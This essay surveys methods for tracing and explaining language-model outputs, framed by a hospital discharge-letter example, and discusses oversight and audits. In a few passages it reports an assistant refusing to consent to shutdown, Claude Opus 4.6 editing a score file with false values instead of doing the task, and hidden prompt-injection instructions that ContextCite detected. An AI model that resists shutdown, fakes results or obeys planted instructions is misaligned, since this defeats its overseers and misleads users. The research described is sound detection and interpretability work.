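With 98 sentences and 32 runs, there are more unknown weights than observations, so infinitely many sets of weights would fit perfectly. ContextCite therefore uses LASSO, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. The penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero. This works if the output depends on only a few sources, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that it often does. In news summaries and answers to factual questions, removing a sentence rarely changed the output's probability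 by a factor of two or more. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), a follow-up, gives the same reason for using LASSO.

In one example, a model answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. Two of the sentences accounted for almost all of the text's effect on the answer, and the effect of removing both was about equal to the sum of the effects of removing each one separately. The simple formula fits well in such cases.

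Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with two small open models on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. They removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the log probability fell. With only 32 random removals, ContextCite did at least as well as methods based on gradients, one-at-a-time deletion, similarity of meaning, and attention weights (numbers that determine how much the model uses each earlier token). Attention weights came close for one model but did poorly for the other, so a method that works on one model may not work on another.

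ContextCite's scores also helped researchers catch errors. When they showed a model only the top-scoring sentences and asked whether these supported its original response, its answers predicted accuracy much better than when it saw the whole text. In another test, they hid instructions in a document to hijack the model's response, and ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. A doctor would probably miss such an instruction on page 40 of a scanned file.

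### When two letters say the same thing

Hospital records repeat a lot of information, which can mislead anyone who tests the influence of sources by deleting them one at a time. Suppose letters B and C both give the aspirin dose. Deleting either letter alone lowers the probability of the summary only from 0.60 to 0.58, but deleting both lowers it to 0.10. Testing the letters one at a time would make it seem that neither mattered.

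Random removal works better because about a quarter of the runs lack both letters. Losing both lowers the log-odds by 2.60, and the fitted formula assigns half of that, 1.30, to each letter before the penalty shrinks the weights slightly. Both letters appear in the results, but each looks half as important as a letter that was the only source of an equally important fact.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, also divide credit among the sources. They average the effect of adding a source to the prompt over every possible order of adding the sources. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) applies them to retrieved documents and notes that the calculation is feasible only for small numbers of documents. Ten documents have 1,024 possible subsets, while 98 sentences have about 3 × 10²⁹. The paper also notes that documents retrieved for the same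 question tend to overlap.

In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined 420 questions about long documents with charts and tables. In one of their two benchmarks, 19.5% of the test questions had a strict copy of a required fact outside the location that the benchmark marked as the source. Among questions about financial reports, 14 of 26 did. The researchers then took answers that four models had got right with a copy in the input. Between 41% and 56% of these answers stayed correct when the researchers hid only the marked location but failed when they hid every copy. This test used only 25 to 32 answers per model, and a language model did the annotation, with two people checking a sample of 60 questions. The effect is large enough that I expect a bigger study to find it too, though the exact percentages may differ.

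Yuan and colleagues recommend hiding all copies of a fact together. This shows whether the answer depends on the fact, but not which copy the model read. If two letters give the same dose, a doctor checking the dose can use either, but an investigator who wants to know which letter misled the model can't find out by deleting them.

### Inseq in practice

Researchers can run many of these calculations in a few lines of code with Inseq, a free Python library for computing attributions (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023). It offers gradient methods, attention weights and methods that blank out or alter parts of the input. Because a generator chooses one token at a time, the result is a grid that scores each input token's effect on each output token. Earlier output tokens also count as inputs.

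A translation model turned "The teacher loses her job" into Dutch as "De leraar verliest zijn baan", which means that he loses *his* job. Scores for the wrong pronoun, *zijn*, measure how sensitive the output was to each word. The word "teacher" scored only 0.03, while the masculine noun *leraar*, which the model had just written, scored 0.13 and the verb after it scored 0.18. Sarti and colleagues offer such scores as a way to form hypotheses, in this case that the model's own choice of noun helped to produce the wrong pronoun. The highest-scoring English word was "her", at 0.21, although the translation contradicts it, so a high score doesn't mean that the output agrees with a word.

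They also tested translation from Turkish, whose pronoun *o* can mean "he", "she" or "it". The model chose "she" for only 5 of 49 occupations. According to two gradient methods, it gave more weight to the occupation word when the real workforce was further from an even split between men and women. A third method, Integrated Gradients, showed no significant relationship. Someone using only that method would have drawn a different conclusion from the same translations.

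### Citations in the answer

Most people see attribution as a numbered link after a sentence. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes how search products produce these links. After the retrieval step, the model writes an answer with citations, which the interface turns into links. The details vary between systems. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) examines a Cohere pipeline in which the model predicts which documents are relevant and which it should cite, then writes the answer without citations, and finally writes it with them.

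A citation marker that the model writes is generated text like the rest of the answer, so it can be wrong in the same ways. It also depends on the model having run a search. *Sources of Truth* (2026) sent 380 mental-health requests to the model gpt-5.4-mini through its API, and the model searched the web for 50.3% of them. The other answers had no citations but still averaged more than 1,300 characters.

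Liu and colleagues proposed two measures of citation quality. Citation recall is the share of statements that their own citations fully support, and citation precision is the share of citations that support their statement. Take a summary of four sentences:

1. The first cites letter A, which fully supports it.
2. The second cites letters A and B, each of which supports half of it.
3. The third cites letter C, which doesn't mention the subject.
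4. The fourth has no citation.

The first two sentences have full support, so recall is 2/4, or 50%. Three of the four citations count as supporting, because two partial citations are acceptable when together they cover a sentence that neither could cover alone. Precision is therefore 3/4, or 75%. Both measures are necessary because a system that attached every page on the internet to every sentence would have high recall but very low precision.

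In early 2023, 34 annotators applied these measures to four search products on 1,450 queries. Average recall was 51.5% and average precision was 74.5%, almost the same as in the example. The products whose answers seemed more useful had lower precision. Liu and colleagues suspect that copying from a page makes a citation accurate but often adds sentences that don't help the user.

Those products are old now, but two studies from 2026 examined Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) split the answers to trending searches into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages failed to support 11.0% of them. The pages conflicted with 4.1% of the claims, and the retrieved text didn't mention what the other unsupported claims described.

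The result for health questions was much worse. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent 3,611 health questions to Google in September. A classifier judged that 47.1% of cited statements had support. It had been too strict compared with human judgements, and correcting for its errors raised the estimate to 56.7%. A further 20.8% of all statements were factual but had no citation. I get about 40% if I count those as failures, as citation recall does, and exclude statements whose cited pages the researchers couldn't read.

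The two studies' results differ partly because Agnoli and colleagues used long medical questions, but the tests also differed. Xu and colleagues counted a statement as supported if any page cited in the answer supported it, while Agnoli and colleagues required support from a page cited for that statement. The stricter test is closer to what a reader experiences when clicking the link beside a sentence, though Agnoli and colleagues note that people rarely do this. When a parent asked about a child who had bumped her head, the overview included advice to keep the child awake, which was not on any of the cited pages. Overviews were also more likely to have no citations for high-risk questions (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%).

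Deep-research tools, which search repeatedly and write long reports, have not solved the problem. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues built two grids for each answer, one showing which sources each statement cites and the other which sources support it. Comparing the grids gave citation accuracies of 40–80%. They used a language model to judge support, and it agreed only moderately with human judges (a correlation of 0.62). They also found that 97.5% of the statements in Perplexity's deep-research reports lacked support from the listed sources. *O-Researcher* (2026), by the makers of a competing model, gives the same product a citation recall of 99.0% and a precision of 30.6%. The two studies used different questions and judges, but differences that large suggest they weren't measuring the same thing, so anyone comparing products by such scores should first check how they are defined.

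A cited page can fully support a statement that is false. Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well the cited pages supported an overview and how accurate it was by physicians' criteria. The cited page may also have had no part in producing the sentence. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes how a model might answer from memory and then add a plausible source. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, estimate that this happens with roughly one citation in seven on questions based on Wikipedia. The doctor can still use such a citation to check the dose, but not to learn why the model wrote it.

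### Influence functions

A model that writes from memory is drawing on its training data. The obvious way to find out which documents mattered would be to leave one out, train the model again and compare the outputs, but nobody can afford to do this for every document. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the effect without retraining. Let *f* be a score for the output, such as its log probability, and let *z* be a training text. The influence of *z* on *f* is

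$$I_f(z) = -\nabla_\theta f^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters and *L*(*z*) is the loss on *z*, the quantity that training reduces. It is easiest to read the formula from right to left. With the minus sign, the gradient of *L*(*z*) gives the direction in which an extra copy of *z* would push the parameters. The matrix *H*, called the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss over the whole corpus curves around the current parameters. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the push in directions where the rest of the corpus holds the parameters firmly in place. The gradient of *f* then converts the movement into a change in the output's score.

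Suppose a model has a single parameter, and raising it lowers the loss on *z* at a rate of 0.2 per unit and raises *f* at a rate of 3 per unit. If the curvature is 4, the influence is 3 × 0.2 / 4 = 0.15. Adding another copy of *z* to a corpus of *N* texts would then raise *f* by about 0.15/*N*.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to models with up to 52 billion parameters. For the largest, *H* would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. The classical formula also assumes that training ended at a single best set of parameters, which isn't true of large networks. The researchers therefore replaced *H* with a related matrix, the Gauss-Newton Hessian, and added a small constant to its diagonal so that it always has an inverse.

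They then approximated this matrix with EK-FAC, which treats the network's layers as independent and builds each layer's matrix from two much smaller ones. One describes the layer's inputs and the other describes the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full matrix has a trillion entries, but the two small matrices have only a million each. A final correction adjusts the scale in each direction. The estimates were about as accurate as those of an older method that took far longer.

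The program still has to compute a gradient for every training text it considers. Grosse and colleagues saved time by considering only texts that shared words with the output and by processing dozens of outputs together. Researchers with smaller budgets can test the method on a shortlist. *Usable XAI* (2024), for example, gave a fine-tuned model the first three sentences of a training text and let it continue. The paper then multiplied the gradient for the continuation by the inverse matrix once, compared the result with the gradients of 100 candidate texts, and checked whether the original text ranked near the top.

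Grosse and colleagues looked for the training texts that most influenced an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, these included a text about Anglican bishops in colonial America and one about an Israeli coalition government. They shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the refusal but had little else to do with it. For a 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential text was a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's crew says goodbye to a computer named Hal, and another described a man close to death in a desert. These shared few words with the refusal but had a similar theme. Influence was also spread over many texts, so usually no single text accounted for an output.

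The researchers acknowledge the method's limits. Influence functions match the results of actual retraining poorly and instead approximate the effects of small shifts around the current parameters. The calculations covered only some of the network's layers and a fraction of the pretraining corpus, so they may have missed more influential texts. They also used pretrained models, although the refusal came from a fine-tuned assistant, and fine-tuning could greatly affect a sentence like that.

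### OLMoTrace's exact matches

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, gave up on estimating causes in exchange for speed and complete coverage of the data. Their tool searches the whole training set of the OLMo models, 4.6 trillion tokens in the case of the largest. It works in five steps:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the output that appear word for word in the training data. An index of the corpus in alphabetical order makes this fast, much as a dictionary lets a reader find a word without starting at page one.
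2. It keeps the most distinctive stretches, which tend to be long and contain rare words. An output of 458 tokens, the average in the speed test, would keep 23.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. It merges overlapping stretches and excerpts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the prompt and the output.

The tracing takes about 4.5 seconds. When an OLMo model wrote that Seattle's Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", the tool highlighted the words and showed training documents that contained them, often with the web address. A user could then judge whether the source was reliable and used the words in the same sense.

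The tool's developers warn against treating a match as a cause of the output or as evidence for it. The program compares two texts after the model has finished, without using the model's parameters. A common sentence may occur in thousands of documents, so removing any one of them might change nothing. The match can also be a coincidence of wording. "Continue aspirin 75 mg" may well appear in the training data, but none of the matching pages is about this patient, whose dose should have come from the prompt. A text can also influence an output without matching it, as the scene with Hal did.

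Small changes in wording are enough to defeat the search. In tests for *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), renaming the variables in pieces of code broke the match at each new name, and for longer pieces the true source no longer ranked first. Even when the search finds matches, few may be in the part of the answer that a user would most want to trace. When researchers traced an OLMo model's answers to moral questions for *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), 86% of the matching tokens were in its intermediate reasoning and only about 1% in the decision itself.

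### Who can run each method

The access that each method needs varies widely. (Attribution graphs, which trace the computation inside a model, need access to its internals.)

| Method | Access needed | Who has it for a closed commercial model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients and attention weights (Inseq) | The model's parameters, loaded on a computer the user controls | The developer |
| Deletion and ContextCite | Control of the prompt, and the probability of a fixed output | The developer; the company that writes the prompt, if the interface returns those probabilities |
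| Checking citations | The answer and the cited documents | Any reader who can open the documents |
| Influence functions | Parameters, training data and a lot of computing power | The developer |
| OLMoTrace | The full training data and an index of it | The developer |

The hospital in Groningen has the patient's notes but can't load GPT-4o into Inseq. If it can see only the output text, deleting a note and asking for a new draft gives weak evidence of whether the note affected the original draft, because random sampling can also change the wording. Its doctors can still check a citation to a note in their own record system. Checking citations is harder for readers of web answers. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found that about 15% of links led to paywalls or missing pages.

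Outsiders with enough computing power can do every kind of tracing in the table on fully open models, whose developers publish the training data as well as the parameters. OLMoTrace runs on one server without specialised AI chips, although it needs 40 terabytes of storage. Developers of closed models could offer the same service without releasing their data, but they have a reason not to, because the matches may expose copyrighted text and personal information.

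## The case for reading a model's confidence, reasoning and internal computation

A doctor who traces a sentence to its sources can learn which notes mattered, but not what the model did with them. ContextCite could rank the note about stopping aspirin first among the sources for "continue aspirin", and she still wouldn't know how "stop" became "continue", or whether the model would write the same thing on a second attempt. Some researchers therefore look for evidence in the model itself. It produced the sentence through a long series of calculations, and whoever operates it can record them all. People without that access can still rerun the model to see how much its answers vary, or read any text it writes before its answer.

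### Confidence as a probability and as a sentence

The measure of confidence that takes the least computation uses the probabilities the model already computes for the next token. The entropy of this distribution measures how spread out the probability is. It is close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability, and it rises as more tokens share it. Both the probabilities and their entropy measure confidence in a wording.

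Companies that sell access to a closed model may also withhold these probabilities. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a workaround in which a second, open model processes the finished text and supplies its own probabilities. These measure the second model's uncertainty, and the two models may differ in knowledge or style. For example, if the second model has learned little about blood thinners, it could give a correct instruction about them a low probability.

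Users can also ask the model how sure it is. The model generates a reply such as "90% sure" in the same way as any other text, so the figure isn't a direct reading of the probabilities above and its accuracy has to be tested. The usual standard is calibration, which means that about 90% of the statements a model marks as 90% sure should be true. A hospital could have doctors check 200 such statements from draft letters. If 180 are right, the figure is accurate, but if only 130 are, it is too high.

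Stated confidence is attractive because it needs no special access and can apply to a whole claim instead of a token. But even good calibration may not help a doctor who is reviewing a single letter. A model that is right 90% of the time and attaches "90% sure" to every sentence is perfectly calibrated, but she can't use that number to decide which sentence to check.

### Semantic entropy

In June 2024, Farquhar and colleagues at Oxford described in *Nature* a way to measure a model's confidence in the meaning of an answer rather than its wording. The research group's post, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (OATML, 2024), points out that people now use "hallucination" for almost every kind of error, although the errors need not have a common cause. The new measure targets confabulations, which *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes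 as statements that the model makes up. Little constrains an invented answer, so the model tends to give a different one when asked the same question again.

A program sends the model the same question several times, with random sampling switched on. A second model then compares the answers in pairs and puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other. "Take 75 mg of aspirin every morning" and "aspirin, 75 mg, once daily in the morning" belong together. "Take aspirin" forms a separate group, because it doesn't imply a dose. In the version that *HalluScan* (2026) sets out, $p_k$ is the share of answers in group *k*, and the semantic entropy is

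$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Suppose ten answers to a question about a patient's aspirin fall into three groups. Seven say to continue 75 mg a day, two say to stop, and one says to take 300 mg. Then

$$H = -(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80$$

The score is in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Ten answers with the same meaning would score 0, and ten with different meanings would score ln 10, or about 2.30, so this score is about a third of the maximum. A program that counted each wording as a separate answer could have given 2.30, even though seven of the ten had the same meaning.

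Ten answers are a small sample. If the model gives the 300 mg answer 10% of the time, there is a 35% chance that it won't appear in ten attempts. With eight answers for continuing and two for stopping, the score would be 0.50, even though the model hadn't changed. More attempts would make the estimate steadier, but each takes as much computation as writing the answer again. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* uses Bayesian statistics to reduce this computation. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids the repeated answers by training a simple formula to estimate semantic entropy from the model's internal numbers during a single run. Unlike the original method, this requires access to those numbers.

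The score measures how much the answers differ in meaning, not whether they are true. If the patient should stop taking aspirin, the ten answers above still score 0.80, even though the largest group is wrong. If the model misreads the note the same way every time, all ten answers are "continue" and the score is 0, the same as for a model that is right every time. An outdated dose in the training data or a faulty instruction from the supplier could have the same effect. As Farquhar put it, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that" (University of Oxford, 2024). A low score is therefore weak evidence that a statement is true, though a high score is a good reason to check it.

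A discharge letter contains many statements, so two complete drafts almost never have the same meaning. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) adapts the method by testing one claim at a time against 25 other outputs for the same prompt, each of which may support the claim, contradict it or do neither. Suppose 15 drafts support "continue aspirin 75 mg", five contradict it and five don't mention aspirin. The entropy is 0.95, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three groups. But if 15 drafts support the claim and the other ten leave it out, the entropy is 0.67, although no draft contradicts the claim. A product for doctors would do better to show contradictions and omissions separately, since an omission raises a different question from a disputed dose.

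### Reasoning before and after the answer

A number that measures how much a model's answers vary doesn't explain any of them. For an explanation, many users read the chain of thought that a model writes before its answer. Suppose a patient goes home on 28 April and needs a check-up in six weeks. The model might write that two days remain in April and 31 in May, which leaves nine of the 42 days, and then give the date as 9 June. The words "leaves nine" are part of the model's input when it computes the probabilities for the date, so changing them to "leaves eight" could change the date it gives.

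An explanation that the model writes after the answer can't have influenced that answer. If the letter already says "9 June" and the doctor asks why, the model generates a likely explanation for that date. It may describe the textbook method even if the network used a different one, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it explained how it had added two numbers. But the explanation may also draw on some of the calculations that led to the answer, because a model's attention mechanism can retrieve internal results from earlier in the text. A reader can't tell from the wording alone whether it did.

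The chain of thought also helps a model solve hard problems. Each token passes once through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps in a row the model can complete before it must write something. Once it writes an intermediate result, that result goes back in at the first layer and the model can build on it with another full pass. Neel Nanda, who leads the language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, makes this argument in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited to one of its papers. He considers chain of thought incredibly useful for monitoring current models because the hardest tasks push them to put intermediate results into the text.

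The argument applies only to steps that don't fit into a single pass. Copying a dose from a note probably needs no written reasoning, so any reasoning the model writes may have little to do with how it chose the dose. Nanda also expects larger models to complete more steps without writing them out, and doubts that monitoring the text will work forever. The argument also doesn't show that the written reasons are the real ones, so researchers have to test that separately.

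Products differ in how much of a model's reasoning text they show. Some display all of it, so a user can look for the step that went wrong, although the text may run to many pages. Others display a summary, which is also generated and can leave out the faulty step, and a reader can't check it against the original. Others show only the answer. Developers have commercial reasons to withhold the full text, since a competitor could train its own model on it. A developer that keeps the text can still use it to investigate a complaint or show it to an auditor, so a regulator may see more of the model's reasoning than the patient's doctor does.

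### Attribution graphs

Researchers who want to know about the silent steps have to look inside the network. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was then Anthropic's lightweight production model. They drew attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the steps between one prompt and one output. The method has four stages:

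1. **Replace.** A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes its activity hard to interpret. The researchers train a second network to imitate the neurons with 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at any time. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as Texas, and the researchers label them by reading the texts that activate them.
2. **Trace.** For one prompt, they calculate how strongly each active feature affects the others and the output. The imitation is never exact, so they add "error nodes" to make up the difference. Nobody can interpret these nodes, but their size shows how much the graph fails to explain.
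3. **Prune.** They remove the features and connections that contribute little, then group related features by hand.
4. **Intervene.** They return to the original model, suppress or strengthen a group of features, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The last stage is necessary because the graph describes the imitation, which may compute the same answer differently from the original model. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion methods paper, develops the same tools on a smaller, 18-layer model.

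Lindsey and colleagues illustrate the method with a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin", and the graph contained two routes to this answer. In one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The other linked Dallas directly to Austin, an association the model could have memorised from similar sentences.

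The researchers then tested the graph on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features also weakened, while those for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital. Finally, they replaced the Texas features in the Dallas prompt with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This would be hard to explain if the model had relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

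A second case shows that the cause of a word can arise well before the model writes it. Given the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it", the model wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers could change the last word by intervening on these features, but only at the line break. They found such features in about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan its rhymes, or the 30 million features don't cover all the words it plans.

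Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and say that even there they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. A quarter is impressive for a network nobody designed by hand, but a hospital that wanted to explain one particular error would probably get no useful explanation, and its prompts are also much longer than the sentence about Dallas.

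The interventions provide less confirmation than they might seem to, because some of the predicted effects between features follow automatically from how the researchers carry out the intervention, and the graph can contain indirect effects that don't exist in the original model. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's actual output, like the switch to "Sacramento". The graphs also copy the original model's attention weights and treat them as fixed, so for a discharge letter they could show what followed once the model had drawn on the surgeon's letter, but not why it drew on that letter and ignored the cardiologist's.

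### Words that the model doesn't write

An attribution graph takes a lot of work for each prompt. In July, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, presented a faster method, the Jacobian lens, which produces a list of words from the middle of a model's calculation. For each token, the model passes a long list of numbers from layer to layer, and every layer adjusts it. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the list for token *t* at layer $\ell$. The researchers calculate how a slight change in this list would change the list at the final layer, for the same token and for later ones, and average the results over 1,000 prompts:

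$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

To interpret a new list, they multiply it by $J_\ell$ and apply the model's usual last step, which scores every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the current state would make the model more likely, on average, to write now or later. Averaging over many prompts filters out effects specific to one context.

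One prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 8, and the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. In a test with 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new word in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate word took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer. This suggests that the model used the intermediate word to compute the answer, and that the swaps didn't work only because the "spider" pattern contained a trace of "8".

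Gurnee and colleagues call the states that combine a few of these word patterns the J-space. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activity but has a disproportionate effect on reasoning. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers found the pattern for the intermediate concept without using the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part explained only 10–15% of the pattern's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases. Swapping the outside part did so in 28% of cases, and in 6% when the researchers kept the J-space from changing in response.

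They also removed the strongest word patterns. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify text and answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, and its summaries became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. A discharge-letter tool also summarises, so the lens should be able to detect part of the relevant processing. The same experiment supports Nanda's argument about written reasoning. Removing the patterns harmed performance on school mathematics problems much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, presumably because the text held the intermediate results.

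In another experiment, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" appeared in the lens just before the answer, and when they replaced the pattern for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model named rugby. So at least some of what a model writes about its internal state depends on that state. This result doesn't show that models can explain why a letter says "continue aspirin", which is far harder than naming a chosen sport.

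The title's "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory in which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether language models have subjective experience, but the comparison led them to test whether many calculations share one pattern. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), gives an example in which replacing "France" with "China" changed the capital to Beijing, the language to Chinese, the continent to Asia and the currency to the yuan. In the full test, which covered countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength.

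The most promising examples for transparency are those where the lens reveals something the output leaves out. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked it to improve a system's performance score. The model edited the score file instead, and "manipulation" appeared in the lens as it typed the false values. An auditor who saw that word would know to examine that step.

But a word in the lens isn't proof that the model used it. When Sonnet 4.5 processed passages in Spanish, the word "Spanish" appeared about equally often whether the model had to name the language or simply continue the text. Replacing it with "French" changed the language the model named, but the continuation stayed in Spanish. The model can also use information that the lens doesn't show. When it continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke them in roughly the right places, although no character count appeared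 in the lens.

The lists have other gaps. The standard lens can show only concepts that fit into one token, and at some points its top words make no sense to the researchers. It also doesn't show how concepts relate to each other. A list with "aspirin", "stop" and "surgery" could refer to stopping the drug before the operation, stopping it afterwards, or having been told not to stop it. Gurnee and colleagues recommend the lens for flagging outputs that deserve a closer look, but do not consider it sufficient for monitoring a model.

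### Replication and later theory

Nanda and two junior researchers repeated parts of the study on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. The tests on several languages and on misspelled words worked, and instructions to think about a concept had a moderate effect. The tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, which Nanda thinks could be because his team made mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model.

The most awkward result came from the two-step questions, where swapping the intermediate concept changed Qwen's answers, but swapping the answer itself always worked better. One possible explanation is that the model's patterns for "France" and "Paris" are so closely related that changing one partly changes the other, with no second step involved. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy. He still finds the evidence for some kind of working memory in language models compelling, and regards the lens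 as an imperfect approximation to it. He expects the lens to be more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them, and to produce many false positives.

Later papers examine what the lens measures. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) shows that it mixes predictions of the next few words with a small number of broader concepts. The paper separates the two and reports that its version of the lens is much better at identifying the correct intermediate concepts. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) argues that the lens favours "coherent" features, roughly those whose effects grow through the later layers in a consistent way. If this is right, an important concept could rank low because it affects the output differently in each context. The theory explains several of the earlier results without assuming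 a global workspace, but the paper takes no position on whether one exists.

Others can test these claims because the lens takes little computing power to build. Anthropic has published the code, and Nanda's team needed about an hour on eight high-end AI chips to build a rough version for an open model with 397 billion parameters. The hospital in Groningen can't do the same for GPT-4o, but Epic could at least generate ten drafts of each letter and mark the statements that differ between drafts.

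## The cases for outside verification and for withholding information

The hospital in Groningen can't make Epic or OpenAI carry out such checks. Some critics think longer published documents wouldn't help the hospital, because it still couldn't check them or act on what it read. They want outsiders to examine models directly. Developers also have doubts about publishing more, because rivals, litigants and attackers would read it too.

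### Seeing without the power to act

Calls for transparency usually assume that people who can see inside a system will understand it, and that people who understand it can govern it. Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, describe ten ways this reasoning can fail.

Powerful companies can resist transparency. Those that trade in personal data have withstood calls for it, partly because information often can't be traced to its origin once it has entered the market. Exposure works through shame, so a company with no reason to fear bad publicity can carry on as before. People who see this happen may become more cynical.

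Disclosure also leaves readers with the work of finding the information, interpreting it and comparing it with what other firms publish, as if they were ideal customers in a perfect market. An organisation can exploit this by releasing so much that nobody finds the important part, for instance by answering a records request with hundreds of reams of paper. A developer that publishes a 244-page system card may not intend to hide anything, but a hospital pharmacist who needs one error rate has the same trouble finding it.

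Even full access to a system doesn't guarantee understanding. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas in 2015, the company's engineers had full access and still couldn't say exactly what had gone wrong. Systems also keep changing, so a complete release of code, training data and test data describes only one version.

Ananny and Crawford would rather look *across* a system than inside it, at the people, organisations, rules and software that together produce its effects. For the discharge letters, that means OpenAI, Microsoft, Epic, the hospital and the doctor who signs, and no model card covers all of them. They accept that access to code may be necessary but object to stopping there. They draw on history and philosophy and don't measure how often disclosure has failed. They also end mostly with questions, such as who has the motive and skill to oversee these systems.

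### An audit by the company's own staff

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposes that a company's own employees audit its AI products. Outside auditors tend to arrive after a product has affected people, and they can usually see only its outputs. Employees can read the training data, question the engineers and recommend that the company abandon the product. In the proposed procedure, they check a product against the company's declared ethical principles in five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection (SMACTR). The paper illustrates these stages with two invented projects, a photo booth that takes the picture when the customer smiles and a tool that screens for child abuse.

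In the scoping stage, the auditors read the product requirements, look at similar products and ask who could be harmed. They do little work on the product itself. They produce an ethical review, which should involve independent experts and members of marginalised groups, and a social impact assessment, which rates the severity of possible harms. For example, a photo booth that fails to detect smiles mostly annoys people, but an error by a child-welfare tool can break up a family or leave a child in danger.

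During mapping, the auditors establish who built what. They list the people involved, draw a plan of the system and interview engineers, because decisions that each seemed sensible can combine into a fault. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering in which a team lists foreseeable failures and their consequences. For the photo booth, one entry would be that the camera might not recognise the smiles of customers with autism.

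The auditors then collect the "artifacts", the documents that the product team should have written during development, including model cards and datasheets. If a document is missing, the auditors can write it themselves or make the team write it. The booth uses the smile detector described in Mitchell and colleagues' model card, and that detector misjudged many older men. A likely reason is that only about 22% of the people in the dataset are over 46, according to its datasheet.

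In the testing stage, they use their list of foreseeable failures to try to make the product fail. They might run the abuse tool on profiles that differ in characteristics linked to race or income. They then rank each risk as high, medium or low. The tests help them estimate how likely a failure is, and the earlier stages have shown how severe it would be.

In the reflection stage, the company compares the results with its principles and writes a plan for fixing the faults. It might retrain the smile detector on more varied faces and switch the automatic trigger off by default. It might cancel the abuse tool. A design history file, an idea from the medical-device industry, gathers the documents from every stage so that someone can later reconstruct the decisions. For the discharge-letter tool, the file would show why the prompt leaves out routine details and who approved that.

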